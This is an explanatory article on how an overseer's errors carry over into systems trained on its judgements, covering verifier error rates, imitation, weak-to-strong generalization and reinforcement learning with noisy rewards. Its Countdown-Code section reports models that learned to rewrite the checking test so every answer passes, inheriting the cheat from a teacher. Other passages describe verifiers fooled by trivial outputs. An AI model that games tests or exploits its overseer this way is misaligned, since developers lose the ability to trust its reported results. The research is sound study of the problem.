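# How an overseer's errors carry over into the systems trained on its judgements

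## What an overseer is and what counts as its failure

In machine learning, an overseer judges a system's outputs while developers train it. The overseer can be a person who rates answers, a program that runs code against tests, another AI model, or some combination. Training relies on these judgements to distinguish good outputs from bad ones, but some of the judgements are mistaken. Since at least 2016, researchers have asked how far those mistakes limit the trained system's reliability. The mistakes sometimes cancel out, but the system can also learn them, and in bad cases training amplifies them until the system does little but repeat them.

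Researchers call the system in training a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. An overseer can guide how training changes those probabilities in two ways. Under imitation, the overseer produces an answer and training makes the policy more likely to give it. Under reinforcement learning, the policy answers first, the overseer assigns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Imitation trains the policy only on what the overseer would have done, while reinforcement learning also strengthens outputs that the overseer accepts but would never have written.

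Some tasks have no good overseer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal can come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. The paper classes designing a city's transit system as "beyond human scale" because no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a proposal, and waiting to see how the network performs takes years.

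### Two ways of being wrong

An overseer makes a mistake when its verdict differs from the *true judgement*, the verdict that a fully informed and careful overseer would give. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) represent the true judgement as a hypothetical ground-truth verifier, V\*, alongside the cheaper verifier, V, that training uses. ("Verifier" is the usual word for an overseer that returns a pass or a fail.) V\* is often too expensive or technically impossible to run, so they did their experiments on sums of decimal numbers, where a computer can check every answer. Much of the clean evidence on overseer error comes from tasks like this, and little comes from real-world settings such as transit systems.

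An overseer makes a *false positive* when it accepts a bad output and a *false negative* when it rejects a good one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give examples of both in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic verifiers. A string-matching program may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and researchers have got AI judges to approve a response that consists of a single colon. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the standard for a good output is partly the developer's choice. If an overseer accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning, a developer who wants correct final answers will count that as a success, while one who wants sound reasoning will count it as a false positive, so the same verdicts give different error rates.

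Suppose a policy that is right 60% of the time gives 1,000 answers, and an overseer accepts 5% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The overseer misjudges 80 of 1,000 answers, or 8%. Of the 560 answers it accepts, 20 are wrong, or 3.6%, which is the relevant error rate for training the next policy on the accepted answers. The overseer also rejects 60 of the 600 correct answers, so it throws away 10% of the good work.

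This overseer's accuracy is 92%, but that figure alone doesn't show either of these things. An overseer that accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones also makes 80 errors and scores 92%, but 80 of the 680 answers it accepts are wrong, which is close to 12%. An overseer that rejects 80 right answers and accepts no wrong ones scores 92% too, and all the answers it accepts are right.

*Youden's J* is a somewhat better summary. It is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which equals the rate at which the overseer accepts good outputs minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In the example, that is 90% minus 5%, so J is 0.85. A perfect overseer has a J of 1, an overseer whose verdicts are unrelated to quality has a J of 0, and an overseer that accepts bad outputs more often than good ones has a negative J. But J doesn't show how the errors are split between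 false positives and false negatives. If the two error rates in the example were swapped, J would still be 0.85, but the share of wrong answers among the accepted outputs would rise from 3.6% to 6.6%.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

These figures don't show which wrong answers get through, so two overseers can match the table above exactly and still have very different effects on a system trained on their judgements. A careless overseer might have a 5% chance of accepting any wrong answer and a 10% chance of rejecting any right one. A gullible overseer might make the same number of mistakes, but with all its false positives coming from accepting every wrong answer that opens with a certain phrase, as 20 of the 400 wrong answers do.

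The careless overseer makes *random errors*. The chance of such an error may depend on whether the output is good, but not on anything else about the question or the output. The gullible overseer's false positives are *systematic errors*, which recur whenever the question or the output has a certain property. Egashira and colleagues, who draw this distinction, deliberately built overseers much like the gullible one. These were programs that rewarded any output containing a chosen word.

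If the error is random, both rates stay constant during training, because no change in the policy alters the odds, but they can change if the error is systematic. If opening with the phrase has no downside, training can raise the number of answers that do so from a few dozen in 1,000 to nearly all of them, and an overseer that began with a false-positive rate of 5% will then accept almost every wrong answer.

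A systematic false positive does not always lead there. If the answer key has a misprint, the overseer will accept the same wrong answer to that question every time. The error is systematic, but the policy cannot use it on other questions. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the overseer and the policy, because training cannot reinforce a trigger that the policy never produces.

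They read the literature as a whole as suggesting that the structure of errors matters more than how often they occur. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is strong in a narrow set of settings but weak elsewhere. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

### Judging work that is too hard or too plentiful

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of judging work that an unaided person cannot judge well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human supervision, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of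 work to become a problem before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and reviewers may run out of time long before the code exceeds what an expert could understand.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions several proposed remedies, including adversarial protocols, AI feedback based on written principles, and supervision of individual reasoning steps. It also groups together iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which both break a hard evaluation into parts a person can supervise. Iterated amplification matters most for how errors carry over, because it uses each trained system as part of the next overseer.

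*Amplification* means combining many calls to a weaker system, often with a person, into a slower and more capable one. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives an example in which a person and a question-answering system together answer a question that the system could not answer alone. Asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, the system returns "I don't know". A person with access to the same system asks it how one measures solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

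It took four calls where one would have been nicer. *Distillation* removes the cost by training a fast system to reproduce or satisfy the slow, amplified one. Christiano and colleagues joined the two into a loop with four processes, which run in parallel:

1. A person takes a question, splits it into subquestions, gives each to the current system and composes an answer from the replies. The developers record every decision the person makes.
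2. A second model learns to predict those decisions, so that the person does not have to sit through the millions of questions that training consumes.
3. That second model, standing in for the person, answers many more questions with the current system's help.
4. The current system learns to give the resulting answers directly, without the subquestions.

At first the system answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The system then learns to answer the simplest questions. With its help the person can answer slightly harder ones, the system learns to answer those too, and the process repeats. At every point the person and the system together are a little more capable than the system alone.

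Their fourth step is imitation, but the amplified overseer could instead grade the system's answers and train it on the grades. Hubinger (2020), which compares 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, treats imitative and approval-based amplification as separate schemes. Both are still mostly research ideas. The 2018 experiments used five toy algorithmic tasks and replaced the person with a hand-coded program, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

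### Where the question came from

Errors can compound in this loop. In the solubility example, the conclusion depends on three replies. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong reply spoils the conclusion, the combination fails about 3% of the time. If we then train a new system to copy that combination faithfully and build the next round from three calls to the copy, the failure rate rises to close to 9%. One more round brings it to 24%.

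Paul Christiano made this argument in October 2016. He argued that under imitation, reliability falls with each round of amplification unless a separate step restores it. He proposed one such step, *reliability amplification*, in which several copies of a system check one another. He thought reinforcement learning had some built-in protection, since an overseer's rare failures change the average reward only slightly. The 2018 experiments showed a mild form of this decline in reliability. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than the trained system was on problems one level shallower, because each correct answer depended on several correct subanswers.

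In 2019 Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, set out to test how bad the effect of a faulty overseer would be. In *Announcing the Farlamp project* (Möhn, 2019), short for "failures in RL-based amplification", he asked under what conditions amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, to learn whether the loop always needs explicit reliability amplification. He later widened the question to include distillation. He planned to adapt the 2018 paper's code from imitation learning to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail on purpose and see what happened to the overall failure rate. Christiano funded the work, subject to review.

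Möhn worked on the project from June 2019 to February 2020. He wrote analyses, adapted the code and ran first experiments on a tiny imitating model, which learned to be more reliable than its overseer. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn (2020) writes that his results were not good enough to persuade Christiano to keep funding him, that two other funds rejected his applications, and that he had started the work knowing too little machine learning. The project ended without the comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning that was its purpose.

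### The carry-over ratio

Answering Möhn's question requires a number that means the same thing under either kind of training. The *carry-over ratio* is the trained system's failure rate divided by the overseer's error rate. A ratio below 1 means the trained system fails less often than the overseer errs, and a ratio above 1 means it fails more often. The overseer in the example errs on 8% of answers, so a trained policy that fails 4% of the time has a ratio of 0.5, and one that fails 24% of the time has a ratio of 3.

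The ratio can be below 1 in the same example. Suppose a developer discards every answer the overseer rejects and trains a new policy to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions. If the training works perfectly, the new policy fails 3.6% of the time, for a ratio of about 0.45.

A ratio above 1 can reflect failures that the overseer did not cause. Before any training, the policy in the example fails on 40% of its answers, which is five times the overseer's error rate, and none of those failures come from the overseer. To separate the failures a policy inherited from those it never learned to avoid, we need to compare it with a policy trained in the same way on true judgements.

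The choice of answers on which to measure the overseer can change the result just as much. If the gullible overseer's policy is trained until every output opens with the magic phrase and is wrong, the policy's error rate is 100%. The overseer's error rate measured before training was 8%, which gives a carry-over ratio of 12.5. On the outputs the policy now produces, the overseer errs every time, so the ratio is 1. Both calculations are correct and describe the same policy, so a carry-over ratio means very little until one knows which answers were used to measure each of its two rates.

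## Systems trained to imitate an overseer

A policy trained to imitate an overseer learns from the overseer's answers, so each mistake the overseer makes becomes a wrong label in the training data. How many of those mistakes the policy repeats depends on whether they follow a pattern and on how the policy picks its answers after training.

Suppose an overseer labels photographs of 100 equally common kinds of mushroom as edible or poisonous, and gets 10% of the labels wrong. If the errors are random, about 90% of the labels for each kind are right. A learner that always gives the most probable label will learn the majority label for each kind, so its error rate approaches zero with enough photographs of every kind. If the overseer mislabels the same ten kinds every time, the majority label for those ten is wrong, and the learner can't tell this from the data. Its error rate converges to 10%,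 and more photographs won't help. The carry-over ratio is close to 0 for the random errors and 1 for the systematic ones.

That holds only for a learner that gives its most probable answer. Language models usually *sample*, drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities they have learned. A learner that has perfectly learned the random overseer's habits gives the wrong label a probability of 10%, so if it samples, it will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as the overseer. Developers can choose something between sampling this way and always giving the most probable answer with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 90% and 10% into 98.8% and 1.2%.

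The averaging also depends on the learner pooling the labels of photographs of the same kind. A learner flexible enough to memorise each photograph separately does not need to average, and can reproduce every wrong label it was shown, including the random ones.

### What random errors cost

Even when random errors cancel out, the learner needs more data because of them. Angluin and Laird (1988) calculated how much more in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, for yes-or-no labels that are each flipped with probability η. Their learner starts with a fixed list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) explains that this replaces the usual search for a rule that fits every example, because there generally isn't one when labels are noisy. It also notes that the proof extends easily to overseers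 whose false-positive and false-negative rates differ, as long as the same bound holds for both rates.

A perfect rule disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η, since it disagrees exactly where the overseer erred. A rule that is wrong on a fraction e of questions disagrees at a rate of

η + e(1 − 2η).

The rates at which the two rules disagree with the labels therefore differ by e(1 − 2η). If η is 10%, a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14% of the labels, and the perfect rule disagrees with 10%. If η is 40%, the figures are 41% and 40%. The noise shrinks the gap between the rules from 5 percentage points to 4 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

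The number of examples needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so the data needed at noise rate η grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with noise-free labels, this is about 1.6 times as much data at 10% noise and 25 times as much at 40%. At 50%, the labels contain no information and no amount of data is enough. The quantity 1 − 2η is Youden's J for an overseer whose two error rates both equal η.

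The learner may not know η in advance. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes Angluin and Laird's procedure for finding an upper bound on η. The number of examples it needs scales with the same factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², up to a logarithm. If an unlucky sample makes some rule look much better than it is, the bound may come out too low.

These results apply to random noise, which *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) calls "relatively benign" compared with two other standard models. In one, an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, and in the other, the adversary corrupts the questions as well. Real overseers are rarely adversaries, but their errors usually aren't random either.

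In Richard Möhn's 2020 experiments, a tiny model became more reliable than the amplified overseer it imitated, possibly because it averaged out the overseer's random errors. If the same held for larger systems, distillation could restore some of the reliability that amplification loses. Möhn warned that experiments like his, with easy tasks, little data and short training runs, don't yield many insights. He wrote that his other results either confirmed how he thought the code worked or were useless because of his own mistakes.

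### Errors over many steps

So far each answer has been independent of the others. When a policy takes a series of actions, an early mistake can put it in a situation that its training never covered.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how a learner's errors can accumulate when it imitates a teacher. Suppose each task has T steps and, in situations the teacher encounters, the learner has probability ε per step of acting differently from the teacher. One departure can lead the learner into situations the teacher never encountered, and in the worst case it then does badly at every remaining step. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's expected total loss can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε.

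With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 10, equivalent to wasting ten of the hundred steps. The learner has roughly a 10% chance of departing from the teacher at some point, after which an average of about 50 steps remain, all of which can go wrong. This rough estimate gives an expected loss of about 5 steps, which is half the bound and grows in the same way. Making the task ten times longer would make the worst-case loss a hundred times larger, as long as the bound stayed below the length of the task.

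A year later, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". DAgger lets the learner act, asks the teacher what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. After several rounds, the learner has seen how to recover from its own mistakes. The excess cost then grows as Tε, which is 0.1 in the example, provided that recovering from a single mistake adds little cost.

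In both bounds, ε measures how often the learner departs from its teacher, so the teacher's own errors have to be added. If the teacher wastes one step in every hundred, plain imitation is guaranteed to waste at most 11 steps, and DAgger at most about 1.1. A learner that copied the teacher perfectly, with an ε of zero, would still waste one. These are upper limits, and if the teacher's errors are random, a learner that picks the teacher's most common action could do better than the teacher. But if the teacher always makes the same wrong move in the same situation, DAgger doesn't correct it.

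### Strong students of weak supervisors

A student can also outperform its teacher because it already has relevant knowledge from earlier training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They used a small model to supervise a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels.

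The *performance gap recovered* is the student's improvement over its supervisor divided by the improvement that training on true labels would have given. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and a comparison model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less than smaller ones. On the third task, predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging because developers use such models to supply rewards in reinforcement learning.

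In one of their experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, got 43.4% of its labels wrong. A student built on a much stronger vision model learned from those labels and got 35.8% wrong, a carry-over ratio of about 0.82. With true labels the student's error rate was 25.1%, so learning from AlexNet's labels raised it by about 11 percentage points.

The language-model students also copied mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. So part of the students' advantage came from stopping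 training before they fit the labels too closely.

Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones. They reduced the copying further by adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, and sometimes hurt, when the two models were close in size.

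An experiment in the appendix separates the effect of the errors' structure from the effect of their rate. Burns and colleagues first built a supervisor that used only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce every judgement the supervisor made, and it barely improved on the supervisor. They then randomly flipped some of the true labels until the labels' accuracy matched that of the first supervisor, and the student did substantially better than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could copy. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had lost the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as expected from the mushroom example.

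Burns and colleagues also flipped the labels of the longest questions in ordinary datasets, again without changing the overall error rate. Students picked up this pattern much faster than the errors of a small model. The researchers saw this as a reason to be wary of their main results. Small models make errors that seem hard for large models to copy, while future models trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

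### Errors that a student cannot copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned part of this into a theorem. They define the *misfit* as the error that remains between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels after training. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.25 and the misfit between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. For the same supervisor error, a larger misfit lowers this maximum.

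The proof is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and the squared distance between two points is their average squared disagreement. The supervisor is one point, and the student can only reach points in a certain region. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor. If the region is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth, which is the inequality above.

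Each step needs an assumption. The student has to predict numbers, with its error measured as squared error. The region has to be convex, meaning that the student can learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn. This is true if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network, but not in general if it adjusts the whole network. The truth has to lie inside the region, and training has to find the nearest point exactly.

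Charikar and colleagues relax the last two requirements in a second theorem, which adds error terms. One grows with the distance between the truth and the student's region, and the others shrink only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data. The first term matters most in practice. A developer can measure misfit without true labels but needs them to check whether the student can represent the truth. If it can't, some of the misfit may come from the student failing to learn correct labels.

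Later papers have extended and criticised the result. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves a version for classification, with misfit defined as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that analyses of this type usually assume the student can represent the truth without explaining why the effect normally requires a larger student, and that they tend to ignore the statistical dependence that training creates between student and teacher.

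### Supervisors that are wrong in a consistent way

The geometry also suggests that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this point for students that project their supervisor's labels onto what they can represent. Such a student inherits the part of the error it can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 0.20, of which the student can represent only 0.05, and another has a squared error of 0.10, all of which the student can represent. The first supervisor's student ends up with a squared error of 0.05 and the second's with 0.10, even though the second supervisor's own error is half as large.

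So a developer can't rank supervisors without knowing which student they will train. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that this holds even if the developer knows how large every supervisor's errors are and how much those errors overlap. Those figures are compatible with a range of outcomes for the student. If the developer uses them to weight several supervisors, the result can be arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, than with the best weighting for that student. The developer needs some true labels to find the better weighting.

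*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests a similar idea experimentally. It examines how a student that is 60% accurate can learn from a teacher that is 70% accurate and reach 75%. The proposed explanation is that the two know different things, so the student can combine the teacher's knowledge with its own. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the models in each of 12 pairs were before training, and checked whether that similarity predicted the student's gain across 15 language tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites the work as evidence that gains depend on how well the student and teacher complement each other, as well as on their accuracy. A student and teacher with the same blind spot can't correct each other's errors there.

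A student is likely to share its supervisor's errors when both learn from data with the same bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies data in which some groups are rare, so that an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. A supervisor that relies on this feature will be wrong mainly about the rare groups, and a student trained on its labels will learn to rely on the feature too. The paper proposes training the student on the supervisor's labels, then retraining it on only the examples where it is most confident, using a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels. This can work only to the extent that the student is less confident on the examples the supervisor mislabelled, and a student that has fully absorbed the bias may be confident on those examples too.

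*Trust Functions* (2026) also tries to decide which labels to believe, but does so by learning when the supervisor is right. It notes that students of weak supervisors had generally still performed worse than models trained on true labels. The danger is greatest when the questions change between training and use, because confident but wrong labels can then destabilise the student's learning.

### Cheating inherited from a teacher

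In all these cases the student's error rate stays close to its supervisor's or falls below it. But it can rise far higher if reinforcement learning follows the imitation, as it often does when developers train reasoning models. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to approve anything. The second is *reward hacking*, which means collecting the reward without doing the task.

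The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning, with the test result as the main reward. Two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took fresh copies of those six and trained them to imitate a stronger teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, before the reinforcement learning. For the imitation stage, the researchers collected about 16,000 worked solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the kept solutions (fewer than 200) were cheats.

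After the imitation stage, the six models still almost never cheated. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and at their peaks cheated on 80% to 90% of their answers. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Reinforcement learning could therefore find and reward a cheat that was too rare to affect the imitating model's behaviour.

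By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had come to cheat more often when it always gave its most probable output (96.3% of puzzles) than when it sampled (85.0%). It almost always cheated by rewriting the test, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without a teacher left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 solutions. With 5%, 10% or 20% cheats, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time, and the share affected only how soon it reached that rate. The 5% set contained 100 cheats, fewer than the model had seen in the original experiment, so the proportion seems to have mattered more than the count. In two small Qwen models, the share also affected the final cheating rate, which was about 19% and 40% with 5% cheats and 45% to 52%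 with the higher shares.

The original cheats got into the training data because the researchers, following common practice, had filtered the solutions with the same test the cheats were designed to defeat. Gupta and Joshi report that keeping only the solutions that really solved the puzzle removes the inherited cheating.

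## Systems trained on an overseer's rewards when its errors are random

In reinforcement learning, an overseer's mistake adds only one wrong reward to the many that the policy receives for similar outputs, and wrong rewards can average out. For this reason, Christiano thought in his 2016 proposal for reliability amplification that reinforcement learning already had some protection against an unreliable overseer.

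Suppose an overseer scores every action between 0 and 1 and fails on 1% of occasions, when its score could be anything in that range. An action's average score is then 99% of its true reward plus 1% of whatever the overseer gives on average when it fails, so it can't differ from the true reward by more than 0.01. Errors can close a gap of at most 0.02 between two actions. A policy that always takes the action with the highest average score will therefore never choose one whose true reward is more than 0.02 below the best. (The real limit is close to 0.01, because when two actions have similar rewards, errors can't move both scores by the full amount in opposite directions.)

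Suppose an overseer scores the actions of a policy that runs a hospital's computers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and errs at random 1% of the time. If the true reward is 0 for deleting the patient records and 0.9 for backing them up, errors can raise the average score for deletion to 0.01 at most and lower the average score for the backup to 0.891 at worst. A policy trained to maximise its average score therefore always makes the backup. A policy trained to imitate an overseer that deletes the records 1% of the time would also delete them 1% of the time.

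### What the argument assumes

The 1% error rate has to hold for every question and every action. Christiano ensured this by modelling an unreliable system as a random mixture, in which a sound system acts 99% of the time and an adversary acts the other 1%. Failure is therefore equally likely on every question. A commenter on his proposal objected that a system may be very likely to fail on some questions. If all of an overseer's failures fall on one action in a hundred, its average error rate is still 1%, but its score for that action can be wrong by 1 instead of 0.01. Training will reinforce the action if the error raises its score.

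The policy also has to find the action with the highest average score, and Christiano conceded that real training may not be that precise. The policy receives individual scores during training, and estimating the average of a yes-or-no score to within about 0.01 can take 2,500 scores. Training may also stop before the probability of a bad action reaches zero. Amplification would then compound the remaining failures, so Christiano thought reliability amplification might still be necessary.

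Finally, the scale must score a catastrophe lower than an ordinary mistake. On a yes-or-no scale both score 0, so the rewards don't train the policy to prefer the mistake. Suppose a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a mistake. If perfect work scores 1 and a catastrophe scores 0, a mistake scores 0.999. The policy will learn to avoid catastrophes, but the overseer's failures, even at a rate of 1%, can hide the difference between perfect work and a mistake. If the scale is widened so that perfect work scores 1, a mistake 0 and a catastrophe −999, the same failure rate can shift an average score by as much as 10, unless the overseer's failures rarely produce extreme scores.

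### Random errors and a yes-or-no reward

Christiano's bound holds no matter what the overseer does when it fails. A much stronger result holds if the overseer's errors are random and it gives a reward of 1 to outputs it accepts and 0 to outputs it rejects.

An overseer accepts a bad output at its false-positive rate. It accepts a good one at a rate of 1 minus its false-negative rate, which is the false-positive rate plus Youden's J. With a true reward of 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, both cases fit one formula:

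expected reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, as the starting point for their corrections. For the overseer that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J is 0.85. A right answer still earns more on average than a wrong one, 0.90 compared with 0.05, but the difference is 15% smaller than it would be with true rewards.

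Right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones for any J above 0. An overseer that gets 40% of its verdicts wrong in each direction has a J of 0.2, because it rewards right answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. Christiano's worst-case bound guarantees very little for an overseer that is wrong this often. Random errors are easier to tolerate than worst-case ones because they can't favour any particular wrong answer over the others.

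### How training uses the weaker signal

Many developers train reasoning models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek popularised with its R1 model. The policy gives several answers to the same question, and the overseer scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then makes the policy more likely to give the answers that scored above average and less likely to give those that scored below.

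Subtracting the average reward removes the formula's constant term, the false-positive rate of 0.05, because it is added equally to every answer's expected reward and to the average. If 60% of answers are right, the average reward in the example is 0.56. Right answers earn 0.34 more than that and wrong answers 0.51 less. With true rewards these figures would be 0.40 and 0.60, so the errors shrink both by 15%.

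Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this, because errors also change how spread out the scores are. The expected gap between the normalised scores of right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For the example overseer and a large group of answers, this gives:

| Share of answers that are right | Gap with true rewards | Gap with the overseer's rewards | Signal that remains |
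|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.49 | 75% |
| 60% | 2.04 | 1.71 | 84% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 2.73 | 27% |

Errors weaken the signal most when the policy is nearly perfect. True rewards then single out the rare wrong answer clearly, but most of the answers the overseer rejects are right.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training:

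rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ standard deviation) × p²(1 − p)².

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. As long as the policy gives some right answers and some wrong ones, everything to the right of the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If J is exactly 0, the policy drifts without direction. If J is below 0, wrong answers increase until the policy gives nothing else. In the first case, which the paper describes as "rate, not fate", the theory predicts that errors affect how long learning takes but not where it ends up.

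On this account, an overseer that is wrong 8% or even 40% of the time can train a policy that ends up with no failures, which would make the carry-over ratio zero. But training could take far longer. Once few wrong answers remain, their share falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if the overseer has no false negatives, so cutting it to a hundredth takes about 10 times as long. If the overseer has some false negatives, the share falls only in inverse proportion to training time, and the same cut takes about 100 times as long.

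Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python programming tasks with errors deliberately added to the rewards. Over two passes through the data, accuracy on new problems rose when J was above 0 and fell when J was below 0. The simplest version of their theory leaves out several common features of real training and assumes that the policy gives the right answer at least occasionally. If p is 1, the equation predicts no change, whatever the overseer does.

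### Experiments with flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 57,000 maths problems. They reversed the rewards for a randomly chosen share of the problems, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. Before training, the model solved about 5% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Its accuracy peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the problems reversed. Training failed when 50% were reversed, the point at which J is 0.

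In these runs, the policy scored about 4 percentage points lower when the overseer was wrong on 40% of problems. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B tolerated the same level of error, though it learned more slowly. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B learned less than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the problems. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. Another possible reason is that the equation describes only the average update, and a policy that seldom finds a right answer may get too few useful updates for the errors to average out.

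It isn't clear whether reversing the rewards for whole problems does more harm than reversing them for single answers. Lv and colleagues expected errors on single answers merely to slow learning. But Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who trained models on programming tasks, found errors on single answers more harmful. When they reversed the rewards for whole groups of answers, at rates of up to 15%, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the error-free run. Reversing the rewards for 10% of single answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

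Losses were much larger in other experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi also describe, found that random reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a policy that learned slowly could not catch up. The researchers also left out clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change the policy. When they restored it in a short test, the policy trained on faulty rewards gained about 6 points, so its absence may explain some of the loss.

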